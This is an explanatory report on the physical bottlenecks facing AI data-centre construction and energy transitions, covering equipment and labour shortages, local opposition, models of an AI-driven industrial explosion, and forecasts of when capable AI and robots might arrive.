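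Turbine makers have good reasons not to expand faster. American power companies ordered far more gas plants around 2000 than they needed, and orders then collapsed. Sales slumped again in the late 2010s, and in 2017 General Electric announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business. A new production line can take two or three years to build and needs many years of orders to pay for itself. If the AI boom ended after four years, the line would have operated for only the last year or two of it. Some customers may also reserve production slots with more than one maker, which makes demand look larger than it is. Scarcity also lets the makers charge more for each turbine. Even a maker that wanted to double its output would need more blades from a few specialised foundries, which also supply aircraft engine makers.

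Electricians are scarce too. AGC's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), from the main American contractors' association, found that 81% of firms with openings for electricians had trouble filling them, more than for any other trade. An apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. In the same survey, 42% of firms said that a shortage of workers had delayed projects, and 29% blamed electrical equipment, but these figures don't show how long the delays were. Panel robots and driverless excavators can't do an electrician's work, and neither can the laborers they free up.

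### How fast can a rich company build?

AI data centres test how far money can overcome these limits. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle expected to spend a combined $700 billion in 2026, up from $400 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Much of the 2026 spending was for chips and data centres.

Delay is very expensive for these companies. Data Center Frontier cites an estimate that a 60-megawatt data centre loses $14.2 million if it opens a month late, or about $237,000 per megawatt. A solar farm that averages a quarter of its full output and sells electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour loses about $7,300 per megawatt from the same delay. So a data-centre developer can afford about 30 times as much per megawatt as a solar developer to save a month.

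The best-known fast project is the first data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. The company says it had 100,000 Nvidia chips running there in September 2024, 122 days after it started the project. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said such a project would normally take about four years, three of them for planning.

xAI moved into an empty Electrolux appliance factory, so it didn't have to put up a building. It also rented gas turbines on trailers, because the site's grid connection was far too small. A 150-megawatt substation was ready only around May 2025. If xAI had waited for it, the project would have taken about a year instead of four months.

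Stargate, the campus that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, is a better guide to new construction. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, puts its cost at well over $40 billion and its peak demand at 1.2 gigawatts. The developer, Crusoe, broke ground in June 2024, and OpenAI said the first part was running in September 2025, 15 months later. Crusoe started six more buildings in March 2025, before the first two were in full use. It had thousands of people on site and planned an on-site gas plant of about 360 megawatts. But the site's owner, Lancium, had announced a large data-centre campus in Abilene in 2021 and had already been arranging its power supply. The first computers were running almost four years after that announcement.

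Money and priority seem to explain most of the speed. xAI and Crusoe could pay for large crews, on-site generators and many tasks done at the same time. They also got chips that other customers were waiting for. Scheduling software may have saved some weeks, but the empty factory and the rented turbines saved months, and a rich company could have used both twenty years ago. AI contributed mainly indirectly, because investors supplied the money based on what they expected from it.

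Most physical transitions can't copy these shortcuts. A data centre can generate its own power while it waits for a grid connection, but a wind farm usually needs the grid to reach its customers. A data centre can also be set up in an empty factory, which isn't an option for a power line.

### Why many data centres are late

Even with all this money, many data centres fall behind. Goldman Sachs expects only 50 to 60% of data centre capacity to come online as planned, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026). Early in 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50% of the large American data centres due that year to be late. By its count, builders had started on only about 5 of the 16 gigawatts due. The figures for delays are forecasts, and some of the announced projects were probably never serious.

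Martucci attributes delays to local opposition and shortages of skilled labour and equipment, while Gillett sees connecting to the grid as the main limit. Some delays come from progress in AI itself. Faster chip design can delay a building, for example, if the owner switches to a new generation of chips during construction and the new chips need different cooling. ThinkSet reports that such changes often lead to extra work at the stage when builders have the fewest workers to spare.

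Local opposition to data centres has grown quickly. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures in ten states that would restrict data-centre construction, by CNBC's count. Voters sided against the data centres in nearly every case, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

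The Memphis project was fast partly because xAI did not wait for consent. It ran its turbines for about a year before the county permitted 15 of them in July 2025. Residents of nearby, mostly Black neighbourhoods objected to the pollution, and civil rights and environmental groups threatened to sue. It is hard to know how many of November's voters had heard about the project. But if other towns now expect developers to treat them the same way, later developers could lose more time than xAI saved.

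### Does the boom slow down other transitions?

The builders of wind farms, power lines and factories need many of the same people and machines. Data Center Frontier describes offshore wind, gas plants, batteries and power lines competing for the same transformer factories and construction crews. A data-centre developer who can pay 30 times as much to save a month will usually outbid other builders for them.

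In AGC's survey, 58% of the firms that reported on the effects of data-centre projects said the projects had increased competition for skilled workers, and 36% said they had made jobs harder to fill. Oxford Economics' *Data Centre Boom Exacerbates Construction Labor Shortages in US* (2026) found that the boom was straining builders in regions such as Virginia and Texas and pushing up costs. Oxford Economics expects data centres to make up only 4.5% of American construction in 2030, but their share of electricians and transformers will be higher because they use an unusually large amount of electrical equipment.

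The boom's effect on the timing of other projects is less clear. In the same survey, 55% of firms had seen at least one project other than a data centre cancelled, postponed or scaled back in the previous six months. Firms most often blamed rising costs, followed by financing. Data centres raise some of those costs, but so do tariffs and interest rates. Over the past year, 37% of firms had cut their workforce by at least 5%, so some people now building data centres might otherwise have been out of work.

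High prices also attract new supply. More than half of the contractors had raised craft workers' pay by more than they had a year earlier, and a quarter had started or expanded training on site. Hitachi Energy is spending $457 million on a transformer factory in Virginia, which it hopes to open in 2028. In December 2025 Crusoe ordered 29 gas turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft start-up that had never sold a turbine.

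A wind farm that needs a transformer in 2027 will get no help from a factory that opens in 2028. Later projects could benefit a great deal, especially if data-centre construction slows down and leaves the new factories short of orders. Other transitions would probably do best if the boom lasted long enough to get those factories built and then eased. The manufacturers' fear of exactly that outcome is one reason they are adding capacity slowly. (The next section asks whether robots could build factories fast enough to change this.)

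## Would far more capable AI remove the physical limits?

Transformer factories and turbine lines expand slowly partly because people have to build and staff them. If AI could control robots that did all this work and also built more robots, a shortage of workers would no longer hold construction back, and factories might multiply at a rising rate. Researchers call this an industrial explosion. Nobody has seen one, so the debate about it relies mostly on models. In some, physical output doubles about once a year, while in another the whole economy is still growing by only 2.5% a year in 2075.

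### Better-directed workers, then robots

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar argue that the early gains would come from human workers. Workers could wear cameras and microphones, and AI could tell each of them what to do next and coordinate everybody on a large site. They multiply three gains:

| Source of the gain | Increase in physical output | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
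| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 times | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | Office workers move to manual jobs once AI does their old ones |
| All three | 12 times, rounded to about 10 | |

A tenfold gain is probably too high an estimate. Top firms tend to hire the best workers, so multiplying the first two gains counts some of the same advantage twice. Top firms also tend to have better machines, which an AI supervisor can't provide. And a crew that works ten times as fast still has to wait for transformers to arrive. But large gains are believable in some trades. The nuclear construction workers who lost three-quarters of their hours to missing tools and crowded work areas could have done up to four times as much with perfect organisation.

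Once people were working about as well as they could, companies would want robots that could replace them. The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years. Forethought estimates that, with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it, that number could double in about a year.

The main calculation uses figures for American manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. If all that value took the form of new buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. This leaves out the cost of labour, but Forethought thinks that having robots work through the night would more than make up for it. Better management by AI might then cut the time by a factor of two to four.

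A cruder calculation starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought raises the estimate to one or two years because the robot's owners would also have to build factories, then halves it because AI would do the engineering cheaply. These figures are rough, and at one point Forethought puts the early doubling time at "a few years" instead of one.

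Growth could then speed up, because companies usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, and the first three take a year each, then those three take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and the next three take nine months. If this pattern continued indefinitely, the number of robots would in theory become infinite after six years.

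Even with far more capable AI, some physical input would run short. Forethought suggests that the shortest possible doubling time for machines might be days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. But these animals grow from food, so they are weak evidence about machines that need steel mills and chip factories.

### How input-output tables give a yearly doubling

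Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has used government statistics to estimate more carefully how fast an economy could grow if it put its whole output into making more of itself. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s and in 1945 used them to predict America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Binder also uses tables that record how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out.

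A toy economy has 100 identical machines and makes only steel and more machines. In a year, one machine can either make 10 tonnes of steel or turn 10 tonnes of steel into a new machine. The economy grows fastest when 50 machines make 500 tonnes of steel and the other 50 turn it into 50 new machines. If 5 old machines wear out, the economy ends the year with 145, and at that rate it doubles in a little under two years. If every machine ran twice as many hours, the economy would almost double in the first year.

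Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) does the same sum for 398 American industries, using tables for 2017. It assumes that AI and robots replace every worker but that production methods otherwise stay the same. A robot body costs $30,000 and works almost around the clock, so it pays for itself in about six weeks if it replaces labour at $30 an hour. The table adds one limit at a time, and each row includes the ones above it:

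| What the calculation includes | Doubling time at today's factory hours (years) | Doubling time with factories staffed day and night (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Poorer ores and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Time to install equipment and put up buildings | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

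Robots matter far less than steel, machinery and buildings. Even if robots and their computers cost ten times as much, the economy in the second row would double in about two years at today's hours. In Binder's third instalment, factories can change their methods to suit robots, which cuts the doubling time to between four and eight months.

Running everything on clean electricity would slow growth. With factories staffed day and night and no construction delays, the doubling time rises from 0.9 years to 1.4 years with nuclear power, or 1.5 years with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. A reader pointed out that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so the 1.5-year solar figure is too low.

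The tables also hide small but essential products inside large industries. An extra billion dollars of "machinery" does not help a turbine maker that needs blades from one of a few specialised foundries. In comments on Binder's series, a reader argued that the most advanced computer chips could be the limit. Binder replied that chips make up too small a share of the necessary capital, but added that he had not investigated in detail and might be missing a bottleneck hidden in a larger sector.

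Vasco Grilo raised a broader objection when he shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder. Grilo thinks the calculations show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right, because Binder calculates what would follow from full automation, and the tables don't estimate whether or when that will happen.

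### How long would the first factories take?

A real economy would also start with most of its machines unable to make more machines. Suppose 80 of the toy economy's 100 machines can only make food and clothes, and need replacing when they wear out. The other 20 make steel and machines. They produce 10 machines in the first year, 5 of which replace worn-out ones. The economy takes a little over six years to reach 200 machines, but less than three more years to reach 400, because by then most of its machines are making machines.

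Binder found the same pattern when he started from today's American economy and did not let anyone's consumption fall. He measures the economy's size by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because everything else needs energy and power plants are slow to multiply. If investors put half of output into growth and new equipment takes half a year to become productive, utility output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3.

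That would greatly speed up an energy transition. If all the added electricity came from clean plants, they would supply at least half the total after the first doubling, even if no old plants closed. The country would add an average of 23% of its original supply each year, compared with about 3% in China's record year for solar. However, Binder's 4.3 years assumes that industries keep their present methods, including burning fossil fuels, so a clean doubling would take longer. The 4.3 years also begin only once AI and robots can do every job that production requires.

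In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots, 81,000 four-legged robots and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. Humanoid output was doubling every six months, but from a very small base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Output of robotic arms, a mature product, was doubling every eight years.

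Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough for most manual work and demand soared. One way to find out is to look at what factories did in wartime:

| Product | Yearly growth in output before | Yearly growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times |
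| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times |

The most comparable cases suggest that a shock multiplies the growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. If such a shock came at the end of 2027, the world could be making 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. But wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks, and even with that power the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

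Estimates based on counting factories and parts are lower. Tesla's Shanghai plant began trial production eight months after construction started, and Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is achievable in China regardless of cost. New plants in most Western countries take two years or more, although a company could convert an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months. So if demand jumped at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building factories.

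Most robot parts are plentiful, but reducers are scarcer. These are precision gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million a year of one important type, and each humanoid needs six, so current production would support only 500,000 humanoids a year even if all of it went to humanoids. Allowing for expansion by gear makers, Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million is plausible. They think more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

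Even these numbers of robots could change construction. Binder assumes that one robot working around the clock replaces about four people, so 10 million robots would do the work of 40 million people, several times the number employed in American construction. The robots would have to be as capable as the people they replaced, which today's humanoids are not. However, Denain and Rivière assume that humans manage the expansion and leave out robots helping to build more robots. Such help would do little for the first factories, because hardly any capable robots would exist yet, but it could greatly speed up later ones.

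### Why weak links could keep growth slow

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti expect that tasks only people can do will slow growth for decades. They call such tasks weak links, because each one limits total output however productive the other tasks become. For example, the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, and the quality of its other parts made no difference. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) uses the example of computing. People today have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than people in the 1970s had, but they are not 100 million times more productive.

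Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a formula:

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = sum over all tasks of αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)

Here Y is total output, Yᵢ is how much of task i gets done, and αᵢ is the weight of that task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 1 or more, unlimited output of a single task makes total output unlimited. If σ is below 1, every task is essential.

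When σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the formula becomes 1/Y = sum of αᵢ/Yᵢ. Now let AI make a group of tasks s times as productive, and let p be their share of total costs. If the inputs to all the other tasks stay fixed, output rises by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, with shares of cost in place of shares of time, so the gain can't exceed 1/(1 − p). For other values of σ below 1, the limit is that number raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.3 in their March 2026 draft, and a later version uses 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The table shows how much total output rises when AI does some tasks with infinite productivity:

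| Share of costs that AI takes over | σ = 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.02 times | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 33% | 1.5 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| 95% | 20 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes an estimate by Jones that output would rise by 19% if all cognitive labour made up half of the economy's inputs and AI replaced it completely. The 50% row matches this estimate.

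These figures leave out any investment or job changes that would follow. If office work, physical work and machines each account for a third of costs and σ is 0.5, making office work free would multiply output by 1.5. If all the office workers then retrained and doubled the amount of physical work, output would reach twice its original level. Forethought's tenfold gain also relies partly on office workers moving into physical work.

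### What happens when automation speeds up automation?

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time. In their model, a richer economy does more research, research improves machines, and firms use the better machines to automate more tasks. To estimate past automation, they had ChatGPT list the tasks in several American industries and estimate the share that machines did in each period. For private business as a whole, the share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement", and halving the estimated rate of automation changes their results a lot.

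They simulate one future that continues past trends and another in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The growth figures are from the March draft:

| | Past trends continue | Everything improves like computers |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve at a task than people do | 3.6 percentage points a year | 9.5 percentage points a year |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% a year by 2030, almost 10% by 2040 |
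| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

Slides that Jones presented in May show faster growth in both futures. Bayesian Investor reports that growth in the computer-like future now reaches 13% a year by 2040, which would double the economy in less than six years. So Jones and Tonetti's model can also produce explosive growth if robots eventually take over the last essential tasks. They expect this to take decades.

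Part of the remaining gap arises because Jones and Tonetti forecast the value of everything the economy produces, including haircuts and nursing, whereas Binder counts physical goods. If robots made solar panels almost free, a country could install ten times as many while its measured income barely rose. Computers are everywhere, but their price has fallen so far that information technology makes up only a few percent of the American economy, according to Jones's slides. The date of a physical transition depends more on the number of panels than on their value, so slow income growth would not rule out a fast transition.

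### Could robots do the last human tasks?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti treat innovation as improving machines at every task together. Coey argues that companies would instead aim their research at the bottlenecks. If a shortage of electricians were delaying billions of dollars' worth of projects, whoever automated wiring would get very rich. Coey also suggests adding AI workers to the model as a separate kind of labour whose numbers can grow through investment. Growth might then be much faster, but Coey acknowledges that nobody can tell how much faster until someone builds that model.

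Bayesian Investor goes further and expects robots to match a typical human at general physical work around the end of this decade. After that, how much the economy depended on each task would hardly matter, because robots could do them all. Energy might still be a limit. Bayesian Investor predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

The evidence for 2030 is thin, consisting largely of AI's rapid progress at office tasks and some impressive demonstrations of robots handling objects. The robots described in the last section could place solar panels, but people still had to fasten them. Jones notes in his slides that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop since the 2005 robot race run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Driving also had far more money and data than most building trades do.

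Jones and Tonetti list some jobs that they think people will still do for several decades, such as teaching kindergarten, caring for a patient with dementia, and rewiring a renovated building. Physical transitions may have fewer weak links than the economy as a whole, since a country can replace its power plants without automating kindergartens. But installing heat pumps and car chargers often requires rewiring old buildings.

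Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, answers that a few remaining human tasks would not limit output much at first. If people were still needed for one task in 20, all workers could move to that task, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Binder thinks that task would probably be automated by then too.

The 20-fold figure is the limit Amdahl's law gives when 95% of the work is automated. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, the same automation raises output only 3.6-fold when σ is 0.3 and the inputs to the remaining tasks are fixed. The difference depends largely on whether freed workers can take over the remaining jobs. An accountant would need training to become an electrician, although an AI that watched and corrected every step might shorten it. The gain would probably start nearer 3.6-fold and rise as people retrained.

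More workers or robots can't shorten some steps, such as a neutron test that has to run for five years. Binder's calculation avoids this problem by assuming that the economy only makes more of what people already know how to make. That includes solar panels, batteries, power lines and existing reactor designs, but not fusion plants. Far more capable AI might therefore speed up the spread of proven equipment much more than the arrival of equipment that still needs years of testing.

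### Finding ways round the outside world

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a middle position in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He lists what would limit even a very intelligent AI: experiments and machines that run at a fixed speed, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these to slow AI down a lot at first, but thinks it would gradually find ways around most of them. He suggests that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Even with this tenfold speed-up, progress would be far slower than the AI's thinking.

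Physical technology offers similar workarounds, such as battery materials that suit existing factories, the stronger magnets in SPARC, and the power-line corridors that SunZia's planners overlooked for years. Each can remove some of the work or waiting, though none makes construction crews faster. Amodei has a financial interest in optimism because his company sells AI, but he is less confident about economic growth than about inventing technology, because growth depends more on what people and institutions will accept.

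In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main limit is adoption. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to use those products, and they expect the last step to take decades. Organisations are slow to change how they work, and where mistakes can kill people, companies have to show that a system is safe before regulators and customers will trust it. Factories, for example, took about four decades to see large gains from electric motors because owners had to rearrange their buildings and the work inside them.

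On this view, a robot that could wire a hospital perfectly would still need certification, insurance and a building code that let it work alone. A more capable robot might pass its tests sooner, but it couldn't do much to speed up changes to a code that a committee revises every three years, unless AI also persuaded the committee to act sooner.

Binder replies that robots run by such capable AI would be more like newly arrived skilled workers than a new kind of machine. They could use existing buildings and tools, so companies wouldn't have to redesign everything around them. He accepts that adoption might take a few extra years, but considers this minor compared with the uncertainty about whether the necessary AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

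### Would permits stop a rich country in a hurry?

Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but not to prevent one, because he thinks some government would always allow the robots. If one American state banned them, investors would build in a neighboring one. A country that banned them would soon face a rival with far more industry, which the rival could use to make weapons.

This argument works better for factories than for power lines. A robot factory can be built anywhere that allows it, and other countries can buy what it makes. But imported solar panels still need a site near the people who use the power, and a line from New Mexico to Arizona has to cross the land between its endpoints, even though some counties in Nevada are more permissive. So an industrial explosion in one country could make solar panels and transformers very cheap everywhere while many grids still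 took a decade or more to change.

A country that doubled its output every year would need about twice as many new sites each year. Starting from 100 sites in the first year, it would need 51,200 in the tenth. A three-year review would not by itself prevent this, because developers could apply years ahead. But if regulators and neighbours accepted only 500 sites a year, construction would level off at 500, however fast the robots worked. Building larger plants on each site would let output keep growing for a while.

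Governments can raise that number when they want to, as the French reactor programme and the 11-day review of the Utah uranium mine showed. A government that feared losing a war or an arms race could take land by compulsory purchase, suspend reviews and let its own agencies build. The Second World War figures show how much faster output can grow when a state does this, but they come from a time when most people accepted the emergency. Without an emergency, faster building might increase opposition, as it seems to have done with data centres.

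Cheap robot labour could also make it easier to reach agreements. An agreement to bury five miles of SunZia's line settled the dispute with the military for a while, but burying high-voltage lines usually costs several times as much as hanging them from towers. If robots dug the trenches and made the cable for a tenth of today's cost, developers could offer to bury the line for every town that objected to towers. They could also pay landowners far more. This wouldn't satisfy people who object to any development of a place, such as the Apache at the Resolution copper deposit.

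### What forecasters expect, and of what

Most published forecasts cover what AI will be able to do, with little on when people will use it to build things. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The update gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

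A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute expects a somewhat different milestone much later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, so its forecasts don't reflect AI's progress since then.

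Neither milestone includes robots that can build a power line. An estimate of the deployment date has to add the time to develop those robots, build the first factories, and make and install the equipment. Suppose the robots are ready two years after the AI, and electricity output then takes Binder's 4.3 years to double. Output would have doubled by 2034 if the AI arrives in 2028, or by 2056 if it arrives in 2050. The 22-year gap between the two arrival dates is much longer than the roughly six years from the AI's arrival to doubled output.

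The six years are the least reliable part of this sum, however. Allowing five years for the robots and another five for permits and safety approval would move the first date from 2034 to 2042. Far more capable AI might then come too late to help a country meet a 2040 target. Planning for many of the projects due in the early 2030s also began years ago, so such AI could at most speed up their final stages.

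The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that, without such robots, sensors and AI-based management could free up to 175 gigawatts of capacity on the world's existing power lines. These tools measure how much current a line can safely carry in that day's weather, which is often more than the fixed limit. They need some equipment on the lines but no new route, so they avoid most of what delayed SunZia.

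The agency also estimates that widespread use of existing AI applications across the economy could cut energy-related emissions in 2035 by about 5%, though it saw nothing at the time that would ensure such use. The estimate excludes any breakthroughs that AI might make, and it is small compared with how much an industrial explosion could raise or lower emissions. If robots multiplied that fast while still running on coal and gas, emissions would rise sharply long before the clean plants caught up.
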